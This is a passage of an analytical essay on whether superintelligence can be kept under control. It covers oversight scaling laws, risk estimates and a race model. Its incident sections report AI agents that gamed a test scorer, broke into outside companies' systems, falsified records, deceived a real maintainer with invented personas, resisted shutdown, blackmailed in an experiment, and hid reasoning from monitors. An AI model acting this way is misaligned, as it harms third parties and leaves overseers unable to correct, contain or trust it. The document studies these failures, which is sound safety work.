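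The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a procedure that judges every possible program, and developers don't need one. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result doesn't rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for some programs. A checker can also refuse to run any program that comes without a valid proof, as in proof-carrying code. Such a checker rejects many harmless programs, but it never has to solve the halting problem.

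An example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose themselves now shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved for a particular class of machines. Busy beavers are simple abstract machines that write the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of states. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) then established, with a computer-checked proof, whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines it had to consider ever stops. Thirteen of the machines needed individual proofs.

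Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply, saying that verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and could run any program. This would make its behaviour very hard to predict. But overseers can restrict what a system does without predicting what it will compute. A web browser, for example, runs programs written by strangers and is designed to keep them away from the user's files. Bugs sometimes cause this protection to fail, and a verified browser could rule out many of them. However, the browser can't stop a program from displaying a convincing lie, and a superintelligence that talks to people could likewise get around its restrictions by lying to them. This is a serious difficulty, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

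In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticizes safety researchers for assuming, without proof, that the control problem can be solved. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, and says that humanity will get only one chance to control it. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that they may be able to make advanced AI safer. But he concludes that they can't make it 100% safe, and that nothing less is enough when human survival is at stake.

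He is right that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, but that doesn't show it is unsolvable, and his standard of perfect safety makes impossibility much easier to argue for. Few human activities would meet that standard, and somebody might reasonably accept a one-in-a-billion risk in return for cures for most diseases. A system that rewrites itself is a harder challenge, because a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof for every change, which is coherent in principle but untested on anything like a superintelligence.

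Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic as anyone about present methods but warns against calling the problem impossible, since a single working design would refute the claim. Yudkowsky says that by "impossible" he has only ever meant that he sees no way to do something, not that it has been mathematically proved impossible. The published arguments show at most that no one sees a way to solve the control problem. The mathematics is a reason to design a system with a proof in mind, which is far easier than building it first and hoping that a proof exists.

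## Estimating the probability of losing control

Developers who can't prove that a system will stay under control can still try to estimate how likely a control method is to fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to quantify the chance of success for each of the most promising control strategies. Tegmark and three graduate students at MIT have tried this for scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise stronger systems.

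### Supervision in stages

Most forms of scalable oversight rely on an answer being easier to check than to produce. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. A judge who knows little about bridges can similarly learn a lot by listening to two engineers who each try to expose the other's mistakes. Other methods break a hard question into parts small enough for the overseer to check.

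A superintelligence may be too much more capable than its overseers for any of these methods to work in a single step. In nested scalable oversight, developers therefore proceed in stages. A model they already trust supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model supervises the next, and so on up to the system they want to control. People directly supervise only the first model. But a model that fools its supervisor goes on to supervise the next one, so every stage has to succeed.

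*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark, estimates how likely such a chain is to hold.

### Guards and adversaries

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a guard and an adversary that tries to get past it. They give both players Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the guard's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the guard's chance of winning is

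p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the guard wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A three-part curve relates this rating to skill at a particular game. The curve starts flat, because slight improvements don't help a model that is too weak to follow the rules. Skill then rises in a straight line with general ability, until the curve flattens again because perfect play can't be improved.

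Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a simple game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win with the right strategy, so a strong enough model can't improve any further. The results showed all three parts of the curve. They then had more than a dozen language models play four oversight games in both roles.

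| Game | The guard's task | How skill rose with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out a secret killer among the players | Faster for guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | Rose for judges but not for debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer says whether another model has hidden a flaw in a program | Faster for adversaries, though guards were ahead | 10.0% |
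| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates and picks the winner | Faster for guards | 9.4% |

The last column is the estimated chance of controlling a system whose general rating is 400 points above the first guard's, using the best number of stages. Guards gained more from general ability in three of the four games, but not enough to make up for starting so far behind. The result for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. In those games, the estimated success rate falls close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

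### When more stages help

Suppose a game favours guards, so that a guard plays as well as an adversary with a general rating 400 points higher. Suppose also that each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in either role, so both slopes are 1. If a guard has to control a system rated 400 points above it, the general gap is 400 but the task gap is 0, so the guard succeeds 50% of the time in a single stage.

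With two stages, the guard first supervises a system only 200 points above it. The guard then has a 200-point advantage at the game, so its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 0.7597. The second system then supervises the target with the same chance of success. Both stages must succeed, and the probability of that is 0.7597², or 57.7%. With three stages, each has an 82.3% chance of success, but the chance that all three succeed is only 55.7%. Two stages are best here because adding a third stage introduces more risk than it removes by making each step easier.

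If neither side had an advantage in the game, a single stage would succeed 9.1% of the time and two stages 5.8%. Nesting can help guards only if they already have an advantage.

### What the games leave out

The adversaries in these games tried to win because the researchers had told them to. Estimating the probability of losing control therefore requires multiplying a game's failure rate by the chance that a real system would try to escape. If that chance were 20%, the 86.5% failure rate in Mafia would imply a 17% chance of losing control in this way. The games also don't measure the risk of losing control gradually.

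A model playing a deceptive role may also deceive less skilfully than one that training has made deceptive. Engels and colleagues suggest training models as adversaries, but they couldn't do this for all the models they used because companies keep many of them private.

Most of the experiments ran between February and April 2025, with models that are now old. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so even the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any gap tested.

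The calculation also treats the stages as independent. If both stages in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 76% of the time instead of 57.7%. But errors could build up, with each supervisor passing on small faults that make the next one worse at its job. The percentages are therefore rough. The model is more useful for choosing oversight tasks, since it gives better odds for those in which guards start ahead and improve faster than adversaries.

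### The Compton constant and the control half-life

Engels and colleagues call the probability that superintelligence escapes human control the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton and his colleagues put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000, which persuaded him to support the test of 16 July 1945. Physicists could calculate how nuclei in the air would react, but nobody has comparable equations for a superintelligence.

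Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. If developers relied once a year on a method that failed as often as the guards in Mafia, its failure rate would be more than 8,000 times the reactor limit. A reactor also has a containment building to limit the harm from a damaged core.

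The risk also depends on how often people run it. Suppose developers have to bring a new system under control at regular intervals, each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives

n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

Multiplying n by the time between rounds gives the control half-life, the time after which people have an even chance of still being in control. A 10% risk per round gives a half-life of about 6.6 rounds, and a 1% risk gives about 69. With a new system every six months, these half-lives are a little over three years and about 34 years. Developers could double the half-life by building new systems half as often, even if oversight got no better.

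This assumes that the risk stays the same and that success in one round is no evidence about the next. Suppose instead that a method has a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of failing the first time. The risk in the first round is still 10%, but the chance of keeping control never falls below 90%. The risk could also rise from round to round, since each system is more capable than the last.

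### What people's estimates refer to

Most of the numbers in public debate come from personal judgement. People often call them all "p(doom)", although they refer to different events.

Tegmark gave his highest figure in a November 2025 debate hosted by Liron Shapira. His opponent was Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. CBS News reports Tegmark's later figure and one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hinton's figure is second-hand. It comes from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which took it from a Wikipedia list. Engels and colleagues report the views of Amodei and LeCun. The survey answers come from Grace and colleagues, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact question.

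| Who | When | Estimate | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | November 2025 | Over 90% | People lose control, if companies can legally launch superintelligence without regulation |
| Tegmark | September 2026 | "Way above 50%" | People lose control in the next few decades, given a "completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots" |
| Hinton | On the list by 2025 | 50% | Human extinction from losing control of superintelligence |
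| Amodei | 2023 | 10–20% | Superintelligence escapes control, as Engels and colleagues interpret him |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI "could kill all humans" within a decade |
| LeCun | Cited in 2025 | Negligibly small | Superintelligence escapes control, as Engels and colleagues interpret him |
| Ball | November 2025 | About 0.01% | AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people, without additional regulation |
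| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Future AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |

Tegmark's two figures are compatible. The first is the probability of losing control if somebody launches superintelligence, while the second also allows for the chance that nobody builds it in the next few decades. If there is a 70% chance that somebody builds it and a 90% chance of losing control once they do, the overall probability is 63%. Neither figure is his forecast of what will happen. He told Ball that he was "quite optimistic", because he doubts that China would allow a race to build something nobody can control.

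Tegmark based the higher figure, "over 90%", partly on his work with Engels, saying that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The published results don't support this. At a 400-point gap, the estimated failure rates run from 48.3% in Debate to 90.6% in Wargames. A wider gap could give 92%, but that would be a less optimistic scenario. Even if 92% were correct, it would apply only to a system that was trying to escape, so "over 90%" is mostly Tegmark's own judgement.

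Ball's figure was low mainly because he didn't think the big AI companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He expected them to call the government instead. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. They disagree largely about whether anyone would recognize a dangerous system in time. If models become better at hiding what they can do, as some of OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest, Ball's argument gets weaker.

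The estimates also change as people repeat them. Ball said "0.01% or something like that", which Shapira later summarized as 0.1%. Tegmark gave Amodei's estimate as 15–25%, without saying what it was a risk of. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reported Hubinger's statement that AI "could" kill everyone simply as a chance of extinction.

### What surveys add

A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the same question. The researchers' mean estimate was more than three times their median because some gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues also asked the question in several ways, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least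 a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The result depends heavily on who answers. People who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event. They were answering a similar question, which asked them to suppose that development was unimpeded. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that people underestimate her survey's credibility because they misunderstand its method. But even a perfectly run survey measures opinion, and AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects on civilization.

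The study of language models put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. They estimated the risk at 10%, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers are hardly independent evidence, since the models learned from text that includes what people have said about the risk.

Some surveys get higher probabilities because they ask about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. Its examples of a catastrophe were more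 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A large cyberattack could cause losses that large without anyone losing control of an AI system.

### Whether anyone should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no comparable theory for estimating its risk. That leaves personal judgement, which can't be checked for a unique event the way a weather forecaster's can be checked over many forecasts. They also object that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement.

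*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody knows the objective probability of AI doom and that people define doom differently, but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities and making policy. This argument has some merit, because governments have to decide one way or another, and letting development continue also involves judging the risk acceptable.

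The reply shows that people can't avoid judgement, but not that a survey average improves it. Suppose a government wants to compare the benefits of AI with the expected number of deaths. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance comes to 800,000. These figures differ by a factor of 500, and the government would have no good way to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject that kind of calculation.

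But the uncertainty doesn't make the danger small. The Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report, which says some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider the risk modest but worth attention because the harm would be so severe. Even Ball's offhand estimate of 0.01% equals the yearly limit on the probability of core damage at a nuclear reactor, and the outcome he had in mind is far worse.

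Before launching a system, Tegmark would require developers to make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the government. If nobody can estimate the risk, no company can show that it is low. Ball objects that he can't prove a negative, so an honest person can never put the risk at zero. Nuclear reactor rules allow some risk, but they require enough knowledge to tell a small risk from a large one.

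### Oversight with a guaranteed error rate

Developers can sometimes get a better-founded number by designing a system to meet it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the average rate of bad outcomes below a limit the user chooses.

An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of them is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score every action too. They don't have to agree on what is best. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and the same overseer's score for the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

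usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose one action has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 6, another has 7 and 2, and the default has 0 and 0. With λ at 0, the system chooses the first action. With λ at 1, the scores are 4, 5 and 0, so it chooses the second. With λ at 4, both actions score below zero, and it does nothing.

After each action, the system adjusts λ according to the result. If the limit is 5%, a harmful action might raise λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lower it by 0.05. One harmful action in 20 then leaves λ unchanged. If harm is more frequent, λ rises and the system becomes more cautious, until it always chooses the default if necessary. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average rate of harm stays within the limit even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eliminates harm.

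In tests on a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers using the method constrained a stronger agent that was working against them. In text-based games that record unethical behaviour, the method greatly reduced violations while the agent still scored well. Observed violation rates were close to the chosen limits in both cases.

This is an improvement on oversight with an unknown error rate, but it works only if someone can tell after each action whether it did harm. The overseers also have to notice that a harmful action differs from the default. If they all give the two the same score, the penalty is zero however cautious the system is. The guarantee also covers only an average over many actions, and λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Such a guarantee is suitable for bad code that a company can fix the next day, but not for an irreversible escape from human control.

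## What tests and incidents with current systems show

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and tried to deceive real people during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody had told them to do either. These models are far below superintelligence, but the cases show what current systems do when a task gets difficult, and how long people take to notice.

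### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. Some tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198.

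OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a message board that one of them had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

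The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Most didn't need to steal answers, because they already had their flags, which they had worked out by cheating. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer, though the investigators had no time to check this carefully. The agents were wrong about the scorer: OpenAI's version didn't check how they got their flags, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they had.

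Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents did sometimes respect ethical limits. When one asked whether it could email a real person for access to some data, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. But in about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

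This behaviour began before July. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden answers during one of the internal model's training runs, and that training had then reinforced the habit. An agent left the first unauthorized message for other agents on 12 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed.

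The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The agreed scope also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

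### Breaches at Anthropic and deception at AISI

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude got into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

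The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued. It took login details and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that this would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but three isolated cases can't establish a trend.

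AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

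In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it did so because deception helped with the task.

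Impossible tasks explain some of this behaviour. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Removing impossible tasks would therefore probably help, but it wouldn't prevent all such behaviour.

### Experiments on shutdown and on recognizing tests

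In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would resist being shut down. Researchers gave the model a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it interfered in 7 of 100.

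o3 may have resisted because it wanted to survive, or because it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, and gave priority to finishing. When researchers at Google DeepMind explicitly told o3 that accepting a shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped resisting, which favours the second explanation for o3. Palisade later found that some other models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when clearly instructed not to.

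Several of the Hugging Face agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. LeCun and Pinker seem to be right that machines needn't have an instinct for self-preservation. But these agents did gather login details and access to other computers because those helped with their task, much as Omohundro's argument predicts.

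Other experiments measured how well models can recognize a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one test record and one real record, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

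In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it suggests that testers might underestimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

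Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in Anthropic's tests, going ahead with an attack because it believed nothing around it was real. Developers therefore can't make a model safe just by making its tests more realistic or by convincing it that it is always in a test. Even perfect knowledge of its situation wouldn't have made Opus 4.7 safe, since it recognized that its target was real and continued anyway.

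### Models that companies have held back

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Testing worked in this case, because OpenAI found the fault before releasing the model to the public.

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for their monitors. That would be worse than what OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's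 evasion tests mostly measured how well that model could hide when told to.

The employees in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* may know far more than outsiders do, but the article gives no test results, and nobody outside the companies can check their claims. It reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses such fears as a distraction. He also says the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, so he seems to disagree with the employees mainly about whether the danger is real.

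Some people at the companies suggest keeping the strongest models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that was mainly responsible. Checks before release, such as those Hinton proposes, would not have prevented the attack unless they also covered what companies do with models internally.

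### Whether anyone lost control

None of these incidents meets the earlier definition of loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. But people noticed some of the incidents very late.

| Incident | How people found out | How it ended | What people couldn't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents | Most agents stopped early on 12 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July | Agents had seen private data and copied some of it to a public page |
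| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic reviewed old records in late July. The earliest breach was in April | One model stopped itself, and an automatic system removed the malicious package. No person intervened during the runs | Agents had taken login details and reached live data, and the package had run on 15 computers |
| AISI's 10 runs | A security alert on 28 July flagged unusual traffic. The behaviour had begun on 25 July | Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour | AISI found no evidence of real-world harm |

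OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but the ability to stop a run is useless until someone realizes it is needed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen login details cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July, eight days after they first broke into Hugging Face's servers, they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

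Luck also helped. At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down. The break-in had therefore lost much of its force before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At AISI, the most serious attempt failed because a volunteer was careful. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

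The agents seldom seemed to think about hiding from people, which made them easier to detect than they might have been. They did frequently try to get around automatic security checks, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained actions that agents had falsified. These falsifications were small experiments meant to help fool the scorer. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have caught agents that were trying to hide from it.

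### A canary or a badly run test

These incidents don't support Tegmark's later remark that loss of control has already happened, but they are a warning, as his comparison with a canary in a coal mine suggests. OpenAI similarly called the incident a "warning shot" and said that present models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

Tegmark went further in July, when he told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals of their own. The later reports mostly don't support this. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal in its six runs. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way that nobody wanted. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the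 agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The distinction between a goal an agent was given and one of its own was less clear for some of OpenAI's agents, which stopped working on the tasks they had been given and gathered whatever access might be useful to the group.

There is also good evidence for seeing these incidents as ordinary security failures. The companies had asked models to hack, removed protections that customers' models have, and failed to watch closely. Anthropic considers its own breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A 100-fold reduction would cut 700 attackers to seven, but a single agent started the message board, so a company that runs enough agents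 might still have a serious incident.

Bad testing arrangements explain how the agents reached real systems, but not why hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company after many had noted that this was outside their task, or why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real. Developers can correct a faulty setting fairly easily, but a model that understands a limit and ignores it is harder to correct, especially if its training rewarded it for doing so.

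This also weakens two reassuring arguments about superintelligence. Thorstad took comfort from GPT-4o's ability to say what would be wrong with a murderous plan to cure cancer. The Hugging Face agents could often say what was wrong with their plan, but this rarely stopped them. The other argument is that a machine with a small, bounded task would have little reason to cause trouble. But a small task doesn't limit the means a machine might use to complete it. Each of these agents had to find only one flag on a limited budget, yet together they broke into another company.

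The incidents can't show that people would be unable to control a superintelligence. The agents made no determined attempt to stay running after people had decided to stop them, so nobody learned whether people could have stopped them if they had. The incidents also don't show that misbehaviour gets worse as models improve, since Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, and OpenAI reports fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol. But a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. These cases only partly support premise 3, because OpenAI had better safeguards that it hadn't switched on.

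These incidents are also an incomplete record, because the public knows only about the ones somebody found. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches, and Anthropic found them only because another company's accident prompted it to look.

Researchers could estimate how many such cases they miss by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one team finds 10 dangerous runs, the other finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 60% of all dangerous runs. If its eight are about 60% of the total, there are about 13. Together the teams found 12, so they probably missed about one. Anthropic is planning an outside review by METR that might allow such an estimate. But the estimate is reliable only if all dangerous runs are about equally easy to find. If an agent hid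 its actions well enough, neither team would find its runs, and the estimate would be too low.

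## Why competing developers and states find it hard to slow down

Premise 4 is that competition keeps developers from waiting until somebody knows how to control a superintelligence. This can be true even if nobody is reckless. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* gives the example of OpenAI spending six more months on safety tests while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed. OpenAI could lose its lead, so it might skip the extra tests even if every company would prefer a slower industry. How hard it is for the companies to slow down depends largely on how dangerous they think winning would be.

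### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each race or pause. Winning is worth 100, and coming second is worth nothing. If either loses control, both are 200 worse off. If both pause, each gets 40 from selling safer, less capable systems. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

In the low-danger case, the probability that control fails is 0.2 if both developers race and 0.1 if only one does. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0. If only one races, it can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, while the developer that paused can expect −20 because it shares the risk but not the prize. In the high-danger case, the probability that control fails is 0.5 if both race and 0.4 if only one does.

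| Danger | A developer's choice | Its payoff if the other pauses | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pause | 40 | −20 |
| Low | Race | 70 | 0 |
| High | Pause | 40 | −80 |
| High | Race | −20 | −75 |

When the danger is low, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 0, although both could have had 40 by not racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising not to race doesn't solve it, because each side does better by breaking its promise.

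When the danger is high, a developer does best to pause if the other pauses, because even an uncontested win isn't worth the risk. But if the other races, racing is still slightly less bad than pausing. Each developer's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to pause, and little trust is needed. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice if a developer thinks the other is more than about 8% likely to pause.

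Tegmark calls the high-danger case a "suicide race". He used the term in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), a statement opposing a proposal to Congress for a crash programme to build AGI. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, with ruinous results for everyone.

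In the example, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust once a lone racer's risk of losing control exceeds 20%. The payoffs are invented, so the threshold is only illustrative. With these payoffs, someone who put the risk at 10% would have no reason to stop racing, while someone who believed Tegmark's "over 90%" would have a reason to.

Both developers also have to recognize the danger before either will slow down. A developer that believes the danger is low will race whatever the other does. If the other believes the danger is high but knows its rival will race, its payoff is −75 if it races and −80 if it holds back, so it races too, even though it expects a disaster.

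### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All teams feel the same enmity, e, towards one another, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another succeeds, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

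The table uses their formulas with µ set at 2, which means the luckiest possible team's head start over the unluckiest is twice what any team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability, even their own | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
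| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

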